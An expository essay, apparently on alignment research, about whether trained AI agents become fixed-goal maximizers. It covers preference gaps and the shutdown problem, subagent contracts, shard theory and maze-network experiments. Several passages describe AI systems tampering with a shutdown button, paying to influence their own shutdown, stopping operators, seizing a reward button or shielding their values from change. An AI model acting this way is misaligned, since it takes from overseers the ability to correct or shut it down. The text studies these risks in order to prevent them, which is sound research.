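The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness, which Gustafsson later discussed. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus a dollar A−. The woman prefers A to A−, and can compare B with neither. She starts with A and knows that she will get two offers:

1. She can swap A for B. She prefers neither, so she may swap.
2. If she has swapped, she can then swap B for A−. Again she prefers neither, so she may swap.

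If she swaps twice, she has the egg back and is a dollar poorer. An agent that tossed a coin at each step would make both swaps a quarter of the time. But her preferences don't require either swap. By contrast, the pizza eater in Gustafsson's money pump for circular preferences can keep her penny only by acting against a preference.

Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. After the first swap she has turned down A, so she won't take A−, and she keeps the album. She loses nothing by her own standards, since she doesn't prefer A− to the album.

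The policy never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. To see why, suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. B is worse than A, so the policy leaves only C. This would go against her preferences if she preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, so everything she could get by giving up A would be worse than A. She would have seen this in advance and kept A. If she lacks the knowledge or the foresight, Thornley blames the loss on that and not on her preferences.

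Gustafsson also has a pump that does force a loss. It relies on the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen. Taking A− at the second step then can't be irrational, since she doesn't prefer the album. Yet the two swaps together are irrational, so the first swap must be the mistake. Gustafsson concludes that she must keep A whenever giving it up would lead to a choice between B and A−, and he builds the pump on this requirement. Thornley replies that a machine following his policy takes account of what it has turned down, so this pump would not force a loss on it either. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) acknowledges that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against circular ones.

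It is a little odd for past choices to matter in this way. In *Pick the sugar*, the philosopher Seamus Bradley discusses someone who can't compare a safari with a scuba diving holiday. On Monday she puts $50 in either the box with the safari tickets or the box with the scuba tickets, and on Tuesday she takes one box. If she puts the money with the safari tickets and then takes the scuba box, she has wasted $50, because she could have put it with the scuba tickets. Thornley's policy prevents this. But if a stranger had offered her the same two boxes on Tuesday, and she had made no choice on Monday, she could have taken either. Some philosophers object that what she is required to do in the same choice should not depend on what she did before.

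Others whom Bradley discusses think that putting the money in the safari box changes her mind, so that by Tuesday she prefers the safari. On their view, she avoids the loss because she has formed the missing preference, and her preferences become complete over time. Thornley's policy is supposed to work while her preferences remain incomplete.

### Why anyone would want gaps

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. He shows that complete preferences make this harder. Suppose a machine's job is to make money, so it prefers a long life in which it makes $2 to an equally long life in which it makes $1. We can compare both with some shorter life.

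If the machine has no preference between the short life and the $1 life, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them, so it prefers the $2 life to the short one. If it has no preference between the short life and the $2 life, it prefers the short life to the $1 one. Either way, it has a preference about when it shuts down. Adding long lives worth $3, $4 and so on creates more of these preferences, because the machine can be indifferent between the short life and only one of the long ones.

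A machine that cares about when it shuts down may have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. This inference needs further assumptions, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six from an earlier argument by Thornley. One is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

Thornley proposes an agent that has a preference gap between any two lives of different lengths but can rank lives of the same length. Such an agent would have no reason to pay for a longer or shorter life, and its designers could ensure that interfering with the shutdown button always costs it at least a little. For decisions under uncertainty, he adds a principle called Timestep Dominance, under which the agent rejects an option if another does at least as well for every possible time the button is pressed and better for at least one. The agent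 therefore won't pay to delay the pressing if, for every possible time of pressing, it would end up with less money than if it had left the button alone.

### Two people order a pizza

The plan works only if the gaps last. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to close them. They picture it as a committee whose members each maximize a utility function and can each veto a trade. In their example the committee is the two of them, sharing a pizza:

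| Topping | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David accept a new pizza only if both prefer it to the one they have. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. The committee therefore has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

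Suppose David and John start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and get one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. With their vetoes, they end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. David's average utility is 2.25 and John's is 1.75.

David and John could agree beforehand to give up both vetoes. They would then get anchovy half the time, as before, and pepperoni the other half, but never mushroom. David's average would rise to 2.5 and John's to 2. The committee would rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences would be complete.

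Giving up both vetoes does not always benefit both of them. If three offers in four are pepperoni, it lowers David's average from 2.375 to 2.25, because he loses anchovy too often. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign the contract, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third. The chance of anchovy then stays at one half, David's average rises to 2.5, and John's rises from 1.875 to 2.

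Wentworth and Lorell generalize this by arguing that some contract of this kind shifts probability from a worse state to a better one whenever an agent prefers one state to another and has no preference between a third state and either of them. If an agent has no such trio of states, they show how to sort its states into groups and assign each group a number, and these numbers form a utility function. An agent that keeps making contracts that benefit it would therefore end up as a utility maximizer.

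Readers found some limits to the argument. If a boat can save only one of two people on a desert island, neither will sign a contract that gives the other the place. Contracts can also cost more than they bring in, and members who disagree about which offers are likely may not agree on terms. One reader asked about the independence axiom, which complete preferences don't guarantee, and Wentworth replied that he had not looked into it much. The argument therefore leads to complete preferences, but more is needed to show that the agent maximizes expected utility.

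### Looking one trade ahead

Thornley answered in the comments that the committee loses out because of its decision rule. It looks only at the pizza on offer and refuses any that a member likes less than the current one. He had already pointed out in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent following this rule can miss sure gains.

He suggested replacing it with the Caprice Rule. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and rules out any sequence if another is at least as good by all the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose any remaining sequence. If the committee has mushroom and knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom, because both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. It ends up with anchovy or pepperoni without needing a contract.

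The disagreement arises partly because Wentworth and Lorell take "no preference" to mean that an agent keeps what it has, while Thornley takes it to mean that the agent may either keep it or trade it. Thornley's agent can therefore accept anchovy as a step toward something better.

Wentworth objected that an agent may plan ahead and still not know which trades it will get. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that if the agent takes anchovy, there is a 50% chance it will get to trade it for pepperoni. Then taking anchovy is a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni, and the agent can compare that lottery with mushroom. If the agent doesn't foresee the trade at all, it may miss a gain, but it won't know it did, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

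A designer might know, though, and could adjust a short-sighted agent in advance. A training process could also make such adjustments. Thornley admits that training could make complete preferences hard to avoid, but he shows that completing them doesn't always help. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and the agent ends up better off by initially taking B in the first and A in the second. An agent that chooses at random goes wrong half the time, and so does one that always chooses A. If the first situation instead has a 60% chance, always choosing B reduces the chance of going wrong to 40%. To reduce it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule.

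He also conceded to Wentworth that an agent with gaps in its preferences may not mind having them filled in, because this would never lead it to do anything it now regards as worse. The rule prevents losses but gives the agent no reason to keep the gaps.

### Do the gaps close by themselves?

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns Thornley's idea into a decision rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent looks at the plans it could still follow and rules out any that is worse than another, along with any it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. If several remain, it avoids any that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier and may pick any of the rest. The rule never requires the agent to act against a preference.

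Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. The proof covers agents that plan afresh at every step, as long as the chances of an event don't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. It also covers agents that reason backwards from the end, without that restriction. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of them includes a strict preference. Petersen also shows that an agent reasoning backwards can still miss a sure gain if it skips the extra check on earlier plans.

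But as the agent turns down more options, the rule might forbid so many choices that the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it can't happen to an agent that knows what choices it might face, because such an agent picks a plan for all of them at the start. His analogy is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

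An agent that discovers new options along the way can be trammelled, meaning that its earlier choices restrict its later ones. Suppose it can't compare apples with oranges but prefers larger ones of each. It turns down a large apple for an orange, then finds it could swap the orange for a small apple. It has to refuse because it has already turned down a better apple, even though it had no preference between the small apple and the orange. Petersen proves a limit on this restriction: however many choices the agent has made, it can still choose freely among the best option of each kind.

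The bound assumes that options fall into separate kinds, with everything comparable within a kind and nothing comparable across kinds. Many ordinary preference gaps don't fit that assumption. Thornley's example is the choice between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, where adding a dollar to either salary doesn't create a preference. Adding a million dollars would for most people, so the two careers aren't separate kinds. The long and short lives in his shutdown proposal are separate kinds, because no amount of money is supposed to make one comparable with the other.

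Wentworth objected that the rule only moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The agent somehow picks a plan, and from then on it acts as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. If one acceptable plan leads to someone pressing the shutdown button and another leads to nobody pressing it, the agent might pick one and then actively stop its operators from changing the result. He said that safety depends on what the agent does, not on what else it would have been allowed to do.

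Petersen answered that no complete ranking predicts what the agent does when it starts afresh. Suppose it prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but can't compare A or A+ with B or B+. Offered A, A+ and B, it may take A+ or B, so a complete ranking would have to rank A+ and B equally. B+ would then rank above A+, and the agent would always choose B+ over A+, but in fact it may choose either.

Both seem right. While the agent carries out one plan, it can look exactly like a maximizer, but no single utility function describes it across many separate tasks. In the discussion of Wentworth's *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley argues that his agent wouldn't resist shutdown even during the first plan, because it already prefers not resisting to resisting. Trammelling can turn a gap into a preference, but it can't reverse a preference the agent already has. This defense is better than the bound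 because it doesn't require every gap to stay open, but it does require the agent to have really learned Timestep Dominance. Wentworth became reasonably optimistic that the problems could be overcome, but maintained that a new decision rule isn't automatically enough.

### A set of maximizers

Petersen's agent gives up completeness but keeps most of the rest of the model. He assumes that its preferences, and therefore its goal, stay the same throughout, and the theorems don't show that they will. The agent judges plans by the outcomes they lead to. It also remembers what it could have had, so its choices depend on the past in a way that a maximizer's don't. But it uses that memory only to avoid worse outcomes.

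Petersen uses a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley to represent the agent by a set of pairs instead of one probability function and one utility function. Each pair has a probability function and a function that measures how desirable things are. The agent prefers one option to another only when all the pairs agree. An agent with just one pair would be an ordinary expected utility maximizer, so an agent with the whole set behaves like a committee of maximizers that must be unanimous. It need not actually contain a committee, since a person who can't compare an egg with an album still has only one mind, and Petersen says that his results don't rely on subagents.

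The agent no longer has to find the best option, because there may not be one. It still has to check whether any of its plans is worse than another, since an agent that skipped this check could take the egg minus a dollar.

### Marbles and matchsticks

Even if an agent with incomplete preferences avoids sure losses, it is still unclear how it should take risks. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks but often can't weigh one against the other. She has no preference between keeping what she has and swapping two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. She values each extra marble the same no matter how many she has, and likewise each extra matchstick, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk.

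Lederman offers her a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which seems a good reason to play. But she doesn't prefer either result to what she has, so it is hard to see how she could prefer to play. Lederman calls the principle behind this objection Negative Dominance: if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second.

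The independence axiom leads to the opposite answer. Start with a roll of a four-sided die that gives Mira four matchsticks, takes four matchsticks, gives four marbles or takes four marbles. She should be indifferent between this and not playing, because the gains and losses cancel within each kind. Now improve two of the results:

- Where she would have lost four matchsticks, she also gains four marbles.
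- Where she would have lost four marbles, she also gains four matchsticks.

She should prefer the improved game to not playing, because it is as good as the coin toss. In two of its outcomes she gains four matchsticks and loses either no marbles or four, which to her is as good as losing two. In the other two she gains four marbles and loses either no matchsticks or four, which to her is again as good as losing two.

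Mira therefore has to give up either Negative Dominance or independence, unless rationality requires complete preferences. Lederman develops a theory that gives up independence. Petersen's agent would accept the coin toss. If one of its utility functions values a matchstick at a and a marble at b, both positive, the toss is worth ½(4a − 2b) + ½(4b − 2a) = a + b, which is also positive. The toss is therefore better than nothing under every function, even though each prize is better than nothing under some functions and worse under others.

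Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a choice between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and a coin toss between two other jobs, one paying $100,000 with 55 days and the other $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who can't compare the first job with either of the others could still sensibly prefer it to the coin toss, because it offers more pay and more vacation than the coin toss does on average.

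The main case is a choice between two coin tosses for someone who can't compare a career as a lawyer with one as a poet. The first toss makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The second makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar of salary either way. The second toss gives her the same chance of each career, with slightly better pay. But whichever way the coin lands, she won't prefer the second toss's result to the first's, so some philosophers think she need not prefer the second toss.

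Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must. If a coin toss gives her either an apple or poison, it shouldn't matter to her which side gives the apple, and the same goes for an orange or poison. Using transitivity and a principle close to independence, they derive from these two cases that it also shouldn't matter which side gives the apple when the other side gives an orange. If the same is true of the two careers, she can swap the sides of the first toss without making it better or worse, and the second toss is then better by a dollar on both sides. The argument will not convince someone who has already given up independence to solve Mira's problem. Neither solution makes Mira pay for something she could have had for free, so simple money pumps give no reason to prefer one over the other.

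### Training agents to have gaps

Ordinary training tends to produce complete preferences because a reward model gives every answer a score, so any two answers can be compared. The people whose choices train the reward model have to pick one of two answers, even if they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a person forced to choose this way will look irrational to the system learning from her, since she may choose differently next time.

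Thornley proposes a small change to training, in which developers give the agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. An agent that always stays on as long as possible then earns less than one that varies, so training pushes agents to choose between lengths at random. Whichever length an agent chooses, it still earns more by doing its job well. Thornley and his colleagues call an agent "useful" if it pursues its goal effectively given each length, and "neutral" if it chooses between lengths at random. A neutral agent could just be indifferent between the lengths, but if it keeps choosing at random when one of the lives becomes slightly more rewarding, that indicates a gap in its preferences.

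Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with simple agents that moved around small grids, and the agents learned to be both useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement learning methods, as well as the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the agents in situations that were not in the training. The neural networks were 11% and 18% more useful than networks trained with a conventional reward, so learning to be neutral did not make them worse at the task. The fine-tuned language model reached maximum usefulness and came close to maximum neutrality.

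The researchers also gave the language models a chance to pay a cost to influence when they would shut down, which was unlike anything in their training. Cullen and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

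Another version of the paper compares four language models trained to be neutral with copies trained on a conventional reward. The neutral models influenced shutdown less often, by 5 to 20 percentage points. The difference was 17 to 27 points when the models had little to gain from influencing shutdown.

An agent with the preferences Thornley wants would never give something up to influence its shutdown, so a model that still does so with a probability of 0.30 doesn't have them yet. It may have learned to vary its choices between lengths without learning that giving something up for a different length is worse than not doing so. The models were also small, and the tests did not involve long plans or chances to alter their own training. The experiments show that developers can train models to choose randomly between lengths with little or no loss of performance, but they did not test whether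 the gaps in a model's preferences would remain if it were able to fill them in.

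## If training shapes values, do those values turn back into fixed goals?

Thornley and his colleagues try to give an agent particular preferences by choosing what to reward. If the agent came to want the reward itself, it would be a maximizer after all. Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking cover satisficers and quantilizers, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training usually doesn't produce agents that want reward. He and Quintin Pope then proposed shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many values, each active only in situations like those where it earned reward.

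### What reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a training algorithm adjusts it according to a number called the reward. A standard textbook describes this as learning to maximize the reward. Turner looks instead at what the number does in policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. After an action, the simplest of these methods changes the network's parameters by

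step size × reward × ∇ log π(action | situation).

Here π is the probability the network gave the action, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. Suppose a robot that sees a piece of trash is equally likely to pick it up or roll past. It picks up the trash and gets a reward of 1. If each action has its own adjustable score and the step size is 1, the probability that the robot picks up trash next time rises from 50% to about 73%.

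The reward is only a multiplier in this formula. The robot doesn't need to know that it exists.

Turner gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "it would be fun to see my friends" or "the pizza shop is nearby." You are then more likely to act on those thoughts in similar situations. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have become stronger, and you might gradually have come to care about reward for its own sake. So Turner accepts that reward can become the goal, but not that it must.

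He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers the reward without the task to the task without the reward. Suppose a person trains the trash robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, and the robot works out what the button does. If the robot pressed the button, it would strengthen its own tendency to press buttons and eventually stop collecting trash. A robot that cares about trash therefore leaves the button alone. Pope adds that it would probably still want to control the button, so that nobody could change its values in ways it didn't endorse.

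This argument already brings back one of the five assumptions. The robot leaves the button alone to keep its current goal, which is what Omohundro and Ngo expected of maximizers.

A common objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, and animals don't aim at that. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for approaching red objects. But this answer gets weaker as training covers more kinds of tasks. An agent that learns to solve mazes, write sonnets and pick up trash can't succeed at all three by approaching red objects, but it can by seeking reward. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, raises this objection, and Turner's essay concedes that a wide range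 of tasks might strengthen reward-seeking.

Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. Critics point out that people plan this way, at least for important decisions, and that very capable machines probably will too. Turner also guesses that if people could have only the pizza or the pleasure of eating it, most would choose the pleasure.

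Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". *Two Notions of a Goal* distinguishes a state that an agent acts to bring about from a measure of success that training uses to change the agent. After training stops, a model still acts, but the measure of success no longer changes it. People never stop learning, so both processes happen in them at the same time.

### From reflexes to plans

Pope and Turner developed shard theory mainly to explain human values. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, introduced it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Their main example is a baby who learns to like juice:

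1. The baby happens to drink some juice, and the taste of sugar triggers a reward. This strengthens a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of her.
2. Meanwhile, her brain is learning to predict what she will see and feel, which gives her a rough model of the room. One day she happens to turn around when there is juice behind her. She sees it, and the reflex does the rest. The reward now also strengthens turning around when her model places juice behind her.
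3. She has also learned to predict the effects of her own movements. Rewards strengthen the habit of making a movement when she predicts that it will bring juice into view, and this is a simple kind of planning.
4. By now she has learned to seek out friendly adults and toys as well. Each of these learned influences is a shard. When a shard is active, it makes her more likely to choose the kind of plan that used to lead to its reward. Pope and Turner call this "bidding" for a plan.

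*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner was working, gives a social example. When a friend smiles, a person's reward center activates, which strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to tell a joke.

A shard is usually much simpler than an agent. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

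One reader objected that genes must account for some of people's biases, since even political attitudes are partly inherited. Turner replied that mathematical ability seems to be inherited too, but that genes probably don't specify it directly and might instead affect how part of the brain learns.

At the start, the baby violates most of the five assumptions. Her goal isn't fixed, because every reward changes the strength of her shards. She may have no way to compare two outcomes if the shards that respond to them are never active together. She isn't consistent, since she may turn towards the juice, back towards an adult, and then towards the juice again. And a reflex to grab juice doesn't involve valuing any outcome.

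It is harder to tell whether she picks the best option, because shard theory doesn't specify how the bids combine. One reader compared the theory to research on the lamprey, a fish whose brain regions compete for control of its muscles. A structure called the striatum selects the strongest bid. An agent built like this always picks the option with the strongest bid, but the bids change with its surroundings, so its choices may not serve a single goal.

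### How the assumptions come back

Pope and Turner describe several ways the baby becomes more like a maximizer. A baby who keeps turning between the juice and the adult reaches neither, so training weakens plans that undo themselves. This makes her more consistent from one moment to the next, but it doesn't require her to value juice and company in the same proportion every day.

Once she can plan, her juice shard responds to the juice in her model of the world. She is now trying to bring about a situation in which she has juice, so she values at least some outcomes. This assumption now describes part of how the agent works, because without predicting where the juice will be, she would have nothing to plan for.

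Goals also become more stable. Suppose someone offers an adult a pill that would make him 10% more accepting of murder. He can predict what he might do after taking it, and his current shards weigh against those actions and therefore against the pill. He can object to the pill simply because he cares about people and sees that it would lead to harm, without a separate desire to keep his values.

Some shards may also weaken others. Chan's summary of shard theory lists nine main claims, one of which is that "agentic" shards, which pursue a goal strategically in every context, will eventually take control. For example, a person who wants to be healthy may avoid walking past the candy store. Her candy shard then has fewer chances to activate and be rewarded, while her health shard continues to be rewarded. If this continues, a collection of context-dependent values could turn into a few that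 apply in every context.

This claim makes shard theory hard to use as an argument that advanced AI won't be a maximizer. Some critics think the theory describes current models fairly well but will stop doing so once models are intelligent enough to reflect on their own values. If Chan's summary is right, the theory itself predicts much of this change.

### What happens in between

Ngo complained that Pope and Turner start with simple habits and end with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but skip the most interesting part, which is how the one becomes the other. Another critic remarked that people had always expected AI to begin as a set of crude habits and end up as a rational agent, without knowing how, and that shard theory leaves the same change unexplained inside the agent's head. Turner agreed that there is a substantial gap.

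In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo suggests how values shaped by training might turn into broader goals. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader, as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it does some good, and start lying whenever that is useful. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might come to value power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

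How far values turn back into fixed goals depends on a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, which is keeping the values one already has. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps models generalize. But each step of training changes a network only slightly, which favors its existing values. People vary in how much they systematize their values. Few become utilitarians, and hardly anyone feels a need to systematize their taste in food.

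Ngo is mainly worried about AI systems that acquire broad goals, but his account also gives reasons to doubt the most extreme outcome, in which a machine fills the universe with a tiny pattern. A machine with its original values would find that goal alien and resist moving towards it. Ngo expects early advanced AI to be more conservative than people because it will have more room for complicated values. Values can also narrow. An AI that values resources may end up valuing only money if it then trains only on tasks where money is the sole resource.

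One commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value a simpler W. It could use W as a shortcut and still care only about X, Y and Z. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to love everyone in it.

Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to keep. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but wrong to push someone onto the track to stop it. They may also think it makes no moral difference whether they use a lever or their hands. These views conflict, so they have to revise at least one, and they could use a broader principle to decide which. Another commenter replied that they could just add an exception, much as chess experts' rules become finer and more complicated with experience.

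The exchange only partly supports Ngo's worry. When an agent's values conflict, it has a reason to change some of them, but patching the conflict may be enough. Whether it then adopts one simple goal depends on how much it cares about simplicity, and Ngo acknowledges that his account is very speculative.

### Dogs and diamonds

Another commenter asked Turner whether bargaining among the shards would eventually produce a single utility function. Turner mostly agreed. He imagines someone who cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work. The daydreaming leaves her with fewer diamonds and less ability to care for dogs, so both values give her a reason to stop. Given enough time and the ability to change herself, she would drop such habits. Turner thinks a wide range of agents like her would settle into something like maximizing expected utility.

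She can stop daydreaming without adopting a utility function, but other kinds of waste are harder to remove. Suppose that at the kennel she gives up one diamond to care for one more dog, and at the jeweler's she gives up caring for two dogs to get one diamond. After both trades she has the same number of diamonds and one fewer dog. She could prevent this by using the same exchange rate in both places. This reasoning, which is similar to Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts between subagents, pushes her towards a single scale for dogs and diamonds.

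Turner limits the conclusion in two ways. First, she would adopt a utility function only if it seemed good by her existing values. If she foresaw that maximizing it would fill half the universe with things that barely resembled dogs and the other half with things that barely resembled diamonds, she would reject it. Second, she wouldn't waste effort becoming consistent about situations she never expects to face. Turner calls utility a "measuring stick" that helps her make sensible plans in certain situations, and he doesn't think she would apply one utility function to everything.

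If he is right, consistency returns only where inconsistency hurts the agent. The commenter still worried that the shards might choose a bad utility function by mistake, or one that suits the AI but not people, and that competition might force AI systems to become maximizers before they were ready.

### Would the right values survive?

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) also describes in detail how an AI might acquire values. In the story, developers want an AI that makes lots of diamonds, because this is simpler than giving it human values. They reward the AI for getting diamonds, and it forms a diamond shard. Later the AI protects its values from further change, and its shards reach an agreement that Turner calls a values handshake.

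Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, thinks the plan would fail. Training a robot only to approach diamonds would produce a robot that does so but isn't intelligent. To make it intelligent, the developers would have to reward it for solving harder problems, and this would create values that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the values related to diamonds might be slightly wrong, such as caring about glittering things or about being near a diamond.

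These errors might not matter much until the AI begins to reflect on its values. Soares points out that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant people or less about people in front of them. The strongest feeling doesn't always win. A person may greatly enjoy mocking political opponents, feel slightly uneasy about it, and eventually side with the unease.

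Turner replied that Soares had overlooked the parts of the story about value drift and the handshake. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, which he called one of the main ways he expects the story to go wrong, but he thinks fairly simple changes to training could fix it. Soares's point about reflection seems harder to answer. An agent that protects its values still has to decide which to protect when they conflict, and a handshake between a diamond shard and several others could leave diamonds with a small share. Neither expects the values to stay as they were when training first produced them.

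A blogger writing as DragonGod rejects the idea that capable agents end up with permanent goals. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) argues that no known animal has a single fixed utility function over states of the world and that deep learning is unlikely to produce one. Fear, play and friendship helped the ancestors of today's mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals value them for their own sake. DragonGod describes the post as low-confidence speculation.

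In the discussion, DragonGod asked an opponent whether they would take a pill that made them maximize one simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, for the same reason they would refuse the murder pill. An agent that protects many different values has a reason not to replace them all with one. So if the assumption that the goal is fixed returns, it can help prevent the other assumptions from returning. It doesn't prevent this if the many values can fit into one complicated utility function, which Turner expects to happen at least in part.

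Another commenter objected that agents with changeable values could still build maximizers, even if they never became maximizers themselves. Satisficers could do the same. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design an intelligent maximizer, and that the search-like processes that do create intelligent systems don't produce maximizers. The commenter replied that someone could put an existing mind in a loop that scores its plans and carries out the best one. This would be inefficient and usually a bad idea, but it is possible.

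### What trained networks do

Critics also complain that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no method for finding one in a network. But unlike a model of a single-minded maximizer, it predicts that an agent's goal will depend on cues that don't affect what the agent stands to gain, and that habits that once earned reward will continue after they stop being useful.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. When Mini's team put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

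They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two. Always guessing that it would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, eliminating more than a third of the errors. The distances were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese.

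A maximizer that valued both the cheese and the corner might also prefer whichever was closer, but it would measure distance in steps, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still helped to predict the choice after controlling for the number of steps. This fits shard theory, since cheese that looks close could activate a cheese shard even when the path to it is long. But a maximizer that was bad at judging path lengths might make the same choices, so the result doesn't rule one out.

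The researchers also looked inside the network, which has 128 channels about halfway through. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the numbers were high where the cheese was. Replacing the numbers in these 11 channels with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the network's most likely move at the point of decision in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in only 11%.

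Setting one of the 32,768 numbers to 5.5 often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The network therefore contains a goal as a working part, and changing that part changes its behavior. But it has at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

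*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* summarizes the results of a University of Cape Town master's thesis that followed this up with a game in which the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. With the locks removed, the agent could go straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. Shard theory predicts this kind of leftover habit, while an agent whose only goal was the gem would have ignored the keys. Arghal and colleagues' language model also picked up a useless key, but far less often.

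The same work makes it harder to say what a shard is. The same channels in this network responded to all three keys and the gem, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time. So separate values may not correspond to separate parts of a network, and looking for "the blue-key shard" might be a mistake. But the network was small, and the study covered only one game.

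Neither experiment shows how simple habits could become an agent that plans, which was Ngo's question. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) describes a network that learned to plan by training on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. Some of its channels represent the direction in which the network will push a box from each square. Learned connections between these channels extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. If the plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another plan can take over. This shows that training can build a planner out of simple parts, but the puzzle defines the goals, so the network didn't have to reconcile competing values.

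Language models differ from these networks because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's original argument depended partly on the assumption that an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training, so there would be no such thoughts to strengthen. He has since written that this doesn't hold for language models and that he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. The training text also includes many stories in which clever AI systems try to maximize their reward, and models may come to represent themselves that way.

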